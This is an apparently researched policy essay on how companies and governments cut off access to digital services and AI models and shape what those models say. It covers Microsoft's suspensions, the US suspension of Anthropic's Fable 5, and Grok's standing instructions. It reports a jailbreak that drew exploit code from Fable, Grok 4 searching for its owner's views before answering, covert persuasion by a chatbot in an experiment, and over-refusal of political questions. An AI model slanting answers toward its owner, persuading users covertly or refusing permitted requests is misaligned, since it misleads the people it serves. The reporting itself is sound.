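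It is hard to establish who disconnected Khan. Microsoft (2025) told Danish media in May that it had been in touch with the court throughout "the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official", and that it had never suspended its services to the ICC. Both statements can be true, since one account can stop working while the court's other accounts continue, but Microsoft did not say who disconnected him. In June, Satariano and Smialek reported that Microsoft had suspended the account and described the suspension as a decision made in consultation with the court.

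In February 2026, Hugh Milward of Microsoft gave British MPs a different account, saying that the decision had been the ICC's and not Microsoft's (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). He compared the court to Parliament, whose own digital service decides whether a member's email works. Microsoft later apologised for an inaccuracy in this testimony and asked the committee to correct the record, according to The Register's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. The company returned to its earlier statement that it had been in contact with the court throughout.

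Even if someone at the court switched off the account, they did so because of a rule made in Washington. The MP Charlie Maynard told Milward that the US government had "a much bigger stick" over Microsoft than anybody else. Milward answered that a company that willingly cut off its customers would not stay in business for long. That is a good reason to expect Microsoft to be reluctant to cut off customers, but it doesn't show that the company could refuse a lawful order.

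Digital Watch's *ICC to replace Microsoft Office with European open-source platform* reports that the ICC has since confirmed it will replace Microsoft Office with openDesk, an open-source office package. A company owned by the German federal government develops openDesk. heise online's *International Criminal Court Kicks Out Microsoft* cites a report in the newspaper Handelsblatt that linked the decision to the sanctions on Khan and to further measures Washington was considering against the court. If Handelsblatt is right, the loss of one account helped lead the whole court to look for another supplier.

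### An Indian refiner under European sanctions

The European Union sanctioned the Indian company Nayara Energy in July 2025 as part of its measures against Russia over the war in Ukraine. WorldECR (2025) gives the main reason as the 49.13% stake held by Rosneft, a Russian oil company. A rule based only on majority ownership would not have covered Nayara, but the EU put it on the sanctions list directly.

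Microsoft then suspended its services, and Nayara lost access to its own data and to software tools it used. Nayara owns about 8% of India's refining capacity and about 7% of its filling stations, according to S&P Global. Microsoft, an American company, had applied European sanctions to an Indian company. Nayara complained that Microsoft was relying solely on its "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions.

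Microsoft had reason to interpret the European sanctions cautiously. It does a great deal of business in Europe, where a breach could be expensive, and Nayara was one of millions of customers. Banks that fear American sanctions turn away lawful customers for much the same reason.

Nayara petitioned the Delhi High Court, arguing that Microsoft had broken its contract. Microsoft restored the services two days after the court issued notice of the case, before the hearing. Nayara says the court closed the case in its favour. According to ThePrint, the court recorded that the immediate grievance was resolved, told Microsoft to address any further concerns, and left Nayara free to return if the problem recurred. The court therefore did not need to decide whether the sanctions had required the suspension. In a statement in Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed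 Of*, Microsoft confirmed that it had restored the services and said it was committed to supporting its customers in India and elsewhere.

Nayara could turn to a court that had authority over Microsoft's business in India and acted within days. Khan had no comparable recourse, because the government that had sanctioned him was the one Microsoft had to obey at home.

### Phone calls stored in the Netherlands

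On 6 August 2025, the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Gaza and the West Bank. The Guardian later reported that a Dutch data centre held up to 8,000 terabytes of this data (republished in the Irish Examiner as *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*). Sources in the unit recalled "A million calls an hour" as an internal slogan.

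Microsoft's terms of service prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The company hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. They examined Microsoft's own financial records, documents and messages, but did not open the customer's files, because Microsoft promises its customers not to. On 25 September, Microsoft's president told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that there was evidence for parts of the Guardian's report, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled certain subscriptions. Smith wrote that Microsoft was "not a government or a country" and, like any company, decided what to offer its customers.

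Smith also thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy promise. A cloud company that doesn't look at what customers store has to wait for someone else to find a breach, while an AI provider that scans every request can often detect one itself. Microsoft had ended an earlier review in May by saying it believed it had kept its human-rights commitments in Israel and Gaza.

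The cutoff probably ended Microsoft's part in the surveillance without stopping it. The unit appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, about seven weeks before Smith's announcement, and intelligence sources said it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the Guardian's request for comment. Berger (2025) reports in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* that Israeli news outlets quoted military officials as saying that the unit had backed up the data and that operations had suffered no damage. The officials had reason to play down the loss, but the early transfer supports their account.

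This is the easiest of the three decisions to defend. The rule concerned how the customer used the product, and Microsoft had published it beforehand. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* adds that the ministry had a chance to show that its use complied. Microsoft continued to supply the ministry with other services, including translation and protection against cyberattacks. It published the summary on 4 June 2026 (Davies and Abraham, 2026, *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*) and promised stricter reviews before it signs national-security contracts.

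Berger thinks companies may have to restrain state surveillance because courts tend to defer to governments on national security. But Berger asks where a company should stop. If Microsoft is entitled to withdraw cloud storage from a surveillance programme, it could perhaps withdraw Word or Windows from the same officials. Security agencies that fear this may avoid foreign suppliers. Microsoft acted only after a newspaper investigation, employee protests and pressure from investors, so a similar programme that no journalist discovers could continue indefinitely.

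### A voluntary review

Governments can also cut off access to AI models. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 seemed to rule out doing so by compulsion. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs officials to build a classified test of how well AI models can attack or defend computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The order also gives officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for giving the government these models up to 30 days early.

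Under one clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or other advance permission for new models. The clause limits only what officials can do under this part, and a later clause preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power over exports.

Before the events of 12 June, Just Security described the order as the work of a "Chokepoint State". The term builds on Farrell and Newman's research on network hubs. It describes a government that organises itself around control of the points through which goods, money and information must pass, and uses that control to reward allies, punish enemies and set rules. Such a government prefers official discretion to ordinary rulemaking, avoids the courts where it can, and offers partnerships to companies it can't compel.

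On this account, the biggest developers would join willingly because they would help write the rules and then become the trusted partners, while smaller competitors waited to join. The order does say that officials will design the framework "with AI developers", and names no one else. The law firm A&O Shearman was already advising companies to approach the agencies early.

OpenAI published a policy paper on the day of the order, and one of its executives told Politico that no single lab should decide alone whether to release a powerful model. This fits Just Security's argument that large companies say such things to gain legitimacy from the state and keep competitors out, but they might also say them because some releases are dangerous.

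Just Security contrasted the voluntary order with export controls, which carry civil and criminal penalties. The administration turned to export controls ten days after signing the order.

### The directive of 12 June

Before the directive, the administration tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release of Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, according to an official quoted by Axios and cited in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the government asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted.

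The directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from accessing either model. Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

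Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) includes a log from a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model last answered just before 9:58 p.m., and a minute later the script received an error message recommending the older Opus 4.8. Access ended more than four and a half hours after the directive arrived, well past the 90-minute deadline if it ran from then.

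Transformer believes the government wanted to end everyone's access to Fable, and chose a ban on foreigners knowing that Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing it entirely. The earlier request for a pause makes this plausible. But the Commerce Department had authority over exports, so an order about foreigners may just have been the one it could issue fastest.

HSF Kramer says that the government had never used export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. Earlier controls mostly covered chips, chipmaking equipment and access to computing power. The firm connects the case with the department's growing use of "is informed" letters, which tell one company that it needs a licence to export a particular product. Nvidia received such letters about sales to China. The government can write a letter much faster than a general rule and reverse it just as quickly, so other companies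 have difficulty predicting how they will be treated.

Most of the people who lost access had nothing to do with the dispute. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the US government and said that losing the models had significantly harmed its business. Even if Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American firm with one foreign engineer could not lawfully have let that engineer use the model.

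### How dangerous the bypass was

The Commerce Department had not responded to a request for comment on the evening of the shutdown, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The government's reasons came out mostly through unnamed officials, who feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" Fable, meaning bypass its safeguards, and reach the hacking abilities of Mythos underneath. The official quoted by Axios also said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national-security systems, which might take a few weeks.

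Anthropic traces the directive to a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and is one of its main cloud suppliers. The researchers had found a way to make Fable identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

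These tests are good evidence that this bypass gave attackers little they could not already get, but weaker evidence about the next one, which might reach abilities that only Mythos has. Anthropic answers that its safeguards make serious bypasses require substantial resources, and that nobody had found a universal bypass, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. It also reports that government researchers tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. But all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale, and the government published no comparable tests of its own.

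The official's second reason also doesn't depend on the Amazon report. If Mythos could break into government systems that nobody had yet repaired, officials might have wanted a delay even if the reported bypass was trivial and weaker models could copy it. HSF Kramer cites a news report of 24 June that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems.

Anthropic objected most strongly to the standard the directive seemed to set. It argued that every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, so recalling a model because of one would stop nearly all new releases. The argument holds if any narrow bypass is enough for a recall. The government may have meant to recall only some models with a bypass, such as those as capable as Mythos, but it announced no standard, so other developers could not tell whether their models would be recalled next.

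### How Anthropic regained access

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that its work with the government had "yielded significant progress" and that it could release Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that the letter did not mention any change to the restrictions on Fable. According to Bove, the approved group consists of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. About 200 firms had used Mythos through Anthropic's own programme for security work.

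For a few days, the government decided which organisations could use the model, a choice that had been Anthropic's. The most powerful version came back before the one with stronger safeguards. That order makes sense if officials trusted a short list of known defenders more than filters on a version open to the public.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, nearly three weeks after it became unavailable. Anthropic's new classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, a term that can cover much more than preventing cyberattacks.

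Anthropic announced four commitments to the government on the same day:

1. **Early access.** For models that are a real advance in areas relevant to national security, Anthropic will let designated officials test the model and its safeguards before broad release, with its own technical staff helping them.
2. **Faster warnings.** It will tell the government about significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, share new safeguards for testing, provide its reports on threats before publishing them, and join the vulnerability clearinghouse created by the June order.
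3. **Resources.** It will set up teams to work on priorities shared with the government and provide a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research.
4. **A common standard.** It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for the severity of bypasses. The scale rates a bypass by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the Amazon finding would score very low on the first criterion. An agreed scale could stop a minor finding from triggering a recall, though the companies drafting it have an interest in low scores.

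Nobody has shown that the commitments were a condition of lifting the controls. Anthropic describes them as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, and Wingrove and Metz found it unclear what the company had to do to satisfy the government. US officials had told Anthropic that the restrictions would end when they had resolved their security concerns. Most of the commitments concern the security of the models, so they are very different from an unrelated demand such as political silence. The promise of compute for government research is the hardest to connect with a bypass of Fable's filters.

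Anthropic never challenged the directive in court, and HSF Kramer concludes that other companies might also get faster results by cooperating than by suing. That is probably sound advice for a single company, but if every company follows it, no judge will decide how far the power extends. Anthropic had a particular reason to avoid a long fight because it had filed confidentially to go public, and Bove points out that investors would worry about a government able to switch off its products.

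### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's letter. It had planned to open access to everyone but, at the government's request, began with a preview for a small group of partners. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI as saying that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, whereas Wingrove and Metz write that the government approved them. If OpenAI only informed the government, it still decided which partners got access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "Bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

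This time the government did not need an export order. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argues that OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. The theory of threats would predict this, and Altman's message suggests that the company would have preferred not to comply. But OpenAI had also said publicly that labs should not make such decisions alone, so it might have agreed to a short delay anyway. The request was polite, but the government had just carried out a threat against Anthropic, so it is hard even for OpenAI to say whether the request was also a threat.

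The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. It was still refusing to release information about it in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Some secrecy is easy to justify, because publishing a test of hacking ability could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass. It is harder to justify secrecy about who chooses the trusted partners or whether a rejected developer can appeal.

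### Licensing in practice

A licensing system requires a developer to get permission before selling a product. After the June directive, Transformer concluded that the United States now had such a system, whatever the executive order said, because the government had shown it would force a model off the market if it objected to the release. The Center for American Progress later reached the same conclusion from the whole series of events, though it concedes that no single step created a licence.

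A developer can still release a model without asking the government. The evidence of government control is also limited to one recall and one request for delay. But a developer that has spent billions of dollars on a model will probably ask first if it thinks the government might withdraw the model at short notice. Asking first would then be close to applying for a licence, but without the published criteria and right of appeal that licence applicants usually have. In terms of republican political theory, this leaves developers more dominated than a strict but public rule would, because they depend on what particular officials will tolerate.

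The Center for American Progress gives two hypothetical examples of abuse. Before an election, the government could treat the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner and refuse the Democratic National Committee. It could also hold back a company's model while a competitor in which the president's family had invested sold its own. The examples show that secrecy would make such favouritism hard to detect, and that it could harm rival parties and firms that never developed a model.

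The same critics accept that governments may need the power to block a release. Developers earn money from releasing a model, while people who never agreed to the risk may suffer if it helps someone attack a hospital or a power grid. Transformer argues that private companies shouldn't decide what risks society must bear. The June events also show the weakness of a purely voluntary arrangement, because Anthropic turned down the request to pause. If the officials had been right about the danger, they would have needed a way to require a pause.

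Anthropic itself says that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress proposes that Congress give the president temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. So the main disagreement is about procedure. The government could fairly reply that an attacker might need only a weekend to act, which could be less time than the procedure takes.

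Transformer also objects that the directive came after the release, when customers already depended on the model. The directive did disrupt customers, but requiring permission before release would not remove the need for recalls, because some bypasses appear only once millions of people have tried the model. If officials had to state their reasons, a court could review an emergency recall within days, the way the Delhi court took up Nayara's complaint.

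### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In another dispute, the US military objected to Anthropic's conditions for using Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted to be free to use it for all lawful purposes. Bove reports that the company refused to give way. After contract talks broke down, the Defense Department declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in March 2026 and began looking for other AI providers.

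Anthropic's limits are use rules, much like the one Microsoft applied to Unit 8200. A critic can reasonably ask why a private company should decide what a democratically accountable military does within the law. Anthropic could answer that it is free to choose what it sells, and that the Pentagon is free to buy elsewhere. The Pentagon had alternatives. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI signed a contract for work on classified systems a day after the government acted against Anthropic, which left Anthropic little power to insist on its terms.

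The government did more than decline to buy. A supply-chain designation marks a company as a danger to military systems, which may put off other customers. HSF Kramer reports that the government also proposed contract terms that would give it unrestricted use of all the AI tools it buys. Under those terms, no developer could sell to the government and keep limits like Anthropic's.

In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). HSF Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence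 its models was itself a security risk.

That argument has some force. A military that relies on a model during an operation has good reason to worry that the supplier could alter or withdraw it, and Microsoft had shown a few months earlier that an American company would disable a military customer's services. But almost any company that runs a closed model for its customers has the same ability, so that ability alone doesn't explain why the government designated Anthropic. The government might answer that Anthropic was the one that had insisted on limits, but that would raise the California court's concern again that the company was being punished for what it had said.

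The government was also inconsistent. In June, while defending the designation in court, it approved Mythos 5 for a group that included federal agencies. Officials may have thought the model was too useful for finding flaws in computer systems to give up, even though they had called its supplier a risk.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

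## Controlling what AI systems say

The appeals court that ruled against Anthropic was concerned that a supplier can change how its model behaves. Ordinary users face the same problem, because the owner of a closed model can change what it tells them about a war, a politician or the owner's own business. A government can press for such changes if the owner needs the government's permission or money.

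A slanted answer, like a secretly weakened one, gives the user no obvious reason to look elsewhere. The gatekeeper's power therefore depends on whether users notice the slant, whether it changes their minds, and whether they check the answer against other sources.

### Five places to change an answer

| Point of control | How it changes answers | What a user can see |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model picks up facts, phrases and attitudes from the text its developer collects | Almost nothing, since developers rarely publish the text |
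| Later training | The developer rewards some kinds of answer and penalises others | At most, a difference from earlier versions or other models |
| Standing instructions | Text that comes before every conversation tells the model how to treat a subject | Nothing, unless the company publishes the text or the model repeats it |
| Search | The system favours or ignores certain sources | The sources it cites, but not the ones it ignores |
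| Output filters | A classifier blocks or replaces a finished answer | A refusal, though not always the reason for it; a replacement may look ordinary |

A government can influence training data without contacting an AI company. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues, reports that 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open collection of training text, matched material that the Chinese state had scripted or coordinated. These made up 1.64% of the collection's Chinese documents, but up to 24% of those that mentioned political leaders or institutions. The researchers then trained Meta's open-weight Llama 2 on 6,400 such documents. When they asked it about Chinese politics in Chinese, it gave a more pro-government answer than the original model nearly 80% of the time.

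The researchers couldn't repeat this experiment on commercial models, whose training data is secret. Instead they asked those models the same questions in Chinese and English, and human raters found the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3% of comparisons. Osmonbekov (2026) points out in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* that none of this shows that Beijing deliberately manipulated American models. It may only have controlled its own press, whose articles developers then collected with their other training data.

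### The owner's instructions to Grok

The easiest way to change an AI system's answers is to change its standing instructions. The best-documented case is Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI). In February 2025, users discovered that Grok had been instructed to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI reversed it once people pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

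In May, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI again blamed an unauthorised change. The company promised to publish Grok's instructions and to stop employees from altering them without review, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. If both explanations are true, Musk did nothing wrong, but each time a single employee was able to change what Grok told the public.

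The changes that summer followed Musk's complaints. When Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to "fix that by morning". Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that the new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's favourite concerns. Musk also accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" after it said that right-wing violence in America tended to be deadlier.

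The New York Times measured the effect by putting 41 political questions to Grok under the instructions xAI had used on different dates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that by 11 July, the answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. A version for businesses, which runs without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers, so the slant came mainly from the instructions, not the underlying model.

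The test also showed limits to what an owner can do this way. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination, presumably because a few sentences of instructions could not override everything it had learned in training. An instruction to be "politically incorrect" had a stronger effect than xAI intended, and Grok praised Adolf Hitler. xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the instruction.

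Musk could fairly say that every developer has to choose some instructions, and that xAI was correcting a bias Grok had absorbed from the press. There is no neutral version of Grok to compare the others with. But he announced the corrections in response to particular answers he disliked, and his dislike is a poor test of whether those answers were wrong.

An owner's opinions can also reach users without anyone instructing the model to express them. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes asking the new Grok 4 which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The model searched for Musk's posts on the subject before answering, which Willison could see because Grok displayed its searches. According to xAI's explanation, which Willison reproduces, the model reasoned that it had no opinion of its own and looked for what Musk or xAI had said so that it could match the company. xAI changed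 the instructions to prevent this.

### China's rules for public AI services

In China, the law sets many of the limits on what a public chatbot may say. Rules issued in 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. Pan and Xu explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the country's internet regulator before release. In 2024, 238 services completed the filing. Loesel (2026) argues in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook* that the system began as light registration but became licensing, because officials started withholding approval until a model's politics satisfied them.

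The current national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It lists 31 risks. Some are political, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, but the list also covers pornography, discrimination, stolen trade secrets and breaches of privacy. A company assesses its service roughly as follows:

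1. It samples each source of training data and rejects any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy".
2. It writes at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks and puts at least 1,000 of them to the model. At least 90% of the answers must contain none of the risks.
3. It writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, and tries at least 300 of each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second.
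4. It keeps a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and updates it every week.

With 300 questions that the model should refuse and 300 that it should answer, it can wrongly answer at most 15 and wrongly refuse at most 15. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", so a company has to produce a model that discusses these subjects acceptably and can't pass with one that refuses to discuss politics.

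The standard also makes users' access depend on what they ask. Providers must monitor what users type and announce that they will take measures, such as suspending service, against anyone who repeatedly enters illegal or unhealthy content. A student who keeps asking about a banned protest could lose the chatbot she uses for homework.

Chinese officials present the standard as a safety measure, and developers everywhere filter some of the same material. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and other companies helped draft the standard. The translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that China can enforce the stricter parts while its AI companies compete fiercely. The political parts seem to get more attention. Pan and Xu describe a campaign from April to July 2025 in which the regulator publicly credited companies with blocking politically sensitive and pornographic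 content more effectively.

### What models refuse and leave out

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, asking each question in 100 separate conversations. Many of the questions were about protests, dissidents and other subjects that China censors online. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five American models, from OpenAI's GPT series and Meta's Llama 2 family, refused more than 2.8% of the time.

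Some of the answers were worse than refusals because they could mislead readers who didn't know the subject. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons technology. Another, when asked about internet censorship, left out the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites, and described the government as creating "a clean space".

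The differences could have causes other than regulation, such as gaps that decades of censorship had left in the training data. To test this, Pan and Xu also asked the questions in English. The Chinese models refused somewhat less in English, but the gap between Chinese and American models was much larger than the gap between languages. The gap between Chinese and American models also shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, which suggests that the Chinese models were not simply worse at answering. ChatGLM, the only one of the four Chinese models released before the 2023 rules took effect, refused least. These results are consistent with government pressure, though Pan and Xu caution that an observational study can't prove the cause, and three of their four Chinese models date from 2023.

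More recent research suggests that counting refusals misses much of the restriction. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tested four Chinese models and found that 23% of their political answers in Chinese deflected the request, for instance by directing the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. A company could therefore reduce refusals, as the national standard encourages, without giving users any more information.

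American models restrict some political speech too. Meta's independent Oversight Board asked ten commercial models for political criticism of leaders in ten countries. According to Osmonbekov, the models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of requests about freer ones. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five protest flyers against Donald Trump but refused all five against Xi Jinping. Google's Gemini 3 Pro often cited laws against insulting the Thai or Cambodian king when refusing. The researchers ran the tests from Australia, where such refusals do less to protect the user than they might in Bangkok.

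This isn't true of every model. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the Oversight Board's requests. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on 50 factual claims critical of China, including that the army violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests. Ten of the models handled these claims much like claims about any other political topic.

### A condition in federal contracts

The US government sets a condition on the political content of the AI it buys. President Trump's July 2025 order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", covers language models bought by federal agencies. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget, sets out the order's two principles. Models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty. They must also be politically neutral, and developers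 may not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgments unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

Agencies must write these principles into new contracts and, where practicable, into existing ones. They must ask sellers for documents such as the model's acceptable-use policy, and they may ask about standing instructions, filters and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. An agency can end the contract if a seller refuses to correct a violation. The guidance exempts national-security systems and expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

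This is much narrower than the Chinese system. A company that rejects the condition loses federal customers but can still offer its model to everyone else. A government is entitled to specify what it buys, and a tax office has good reason to want a truthful, nonpartisan model. Hickok (2026) finds the guidance too weak, because it lets sellers evaluate themselves and requires little scrutiny of existing contracts.

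The difficulty is that officials decide what counts as ideology. In March 2026, the government's central purchasing agency proposed a stricter contract clause that gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of forbidden "ideological dogma". The June revision removed the example but kept the ban. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, explain that contractors would now have to "ensure" compliance instead of making commercial efforts to comply. The government could test a model without warning, and wouldn't have to reveal the test unless it used the result against the contractor. A contractor that doesn't know what the test is may make its model avoid anything an official could dislike.

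The March draft also barred refusals based on a company's own policies and allowed any lawful government use, which the Pentagon also wanted from Anthropic. The June version dropped both terms, so companies' objections evidently had some effect.

The condition could still affect the public. A company can give the government a version with different standing instructions, as xAI does for businesses, without changing the answers everyone else gets. But if it meets the condition through further training, it may find it cheaper to sell the same model to everyone.

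Loesel fears more direct pressure. A government that reviews models before release might begin by asking about cyberattacks and later demand that a developer "explain why your model disagrees with federal policy on X". Anthropic's published commitments to the government include nothing like this, but the administration has declined to publish the testing framework, so outsiders can't check it.

### Whether AI answers change opinions

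A chatbot that argues openly can be very persuasive. In one experiment, more than 2,000 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of a political advertisement. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland. But Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, so the results may not apply to real campaigns.

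*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger experiments, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The most persuasive ordinary version of GPT-4o moved opinions by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale. A month after talking to a GPT-4o model, participants retained 36% to 42% of the original change.

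These experiments also show that the owners of the largest models have no monopoly on persuasive AI, though they do have far more users. Training with ten times the computing power increased persuasion by only about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in later training were 3.5 points apart. With special training, a small open-weight model became about as persuasive as one of the GPT-4o versions. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

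In all these experiments, researchers arranged the political conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when it has to arise by itself. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, some participants used a version that argued against their opinion of a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. Another group had one openly persuasive conversation on the same subject at the end of the eight weeks.

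In a separate test, the researchers told participants to discuss social media, and gave some of them a chatbot that favoured it. The results are in standard deviations, which measure a shift against the normal spread of opinion:

| What the chatbot did | Exposure | Shift in opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Slipped in arguments about basic income | Eight weeks | 0.034 |
| Favoured social media when people had to discuss it | One task | 0.168 |
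| Argued openly about basic income | One conversation | 0.36 |

In a hypothetical vote on a basic income, the open conversation would have moved 21 voters in 100. The eight weeks of hidden persuasion would have moved about one in 100, and that estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. If three in ten voters used a chatbot, a one-point shift among its users would move the whole electorate by only 0.3 points.

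The hidden version failed partly because it had few openings to bring up basic income. The topic came up in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants in that group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Participants whose earlier conversations offered more openings heard more of the arguments but were no more persuaded.

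This is good evidence against the idea that an owner can easily and secretly steer a whole population on a chosen issue. It is weaker evidence about how slanted answers affect people who ask about the issue. The social media test is closer to that situation, and its effect was about five times as large and more than half of it remained three weeks later. None of these experiments measured what happens when every available model leaves out the same protest or prisoner for years. A change of opinion in a survey also doesn't show that people would obey an order or give up a right.

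Politics is a small part of what people discuss with chatbots. In the last week of September 2026, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. These are percentages of conversations, not people, and they exclude AI answers in search engines. If 100 million people each had ten conversations a week, 0.51% would still be about five million conversations.

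### Comparing one model with another

Users who distrust one chatbot can ask another. This should restrain a chatbot's owner more than a newspaper's, because checking an answer takes a minute and is often free. An obvious slant could also drive customers away. In the eight-week experiment, people who used the persuasive chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

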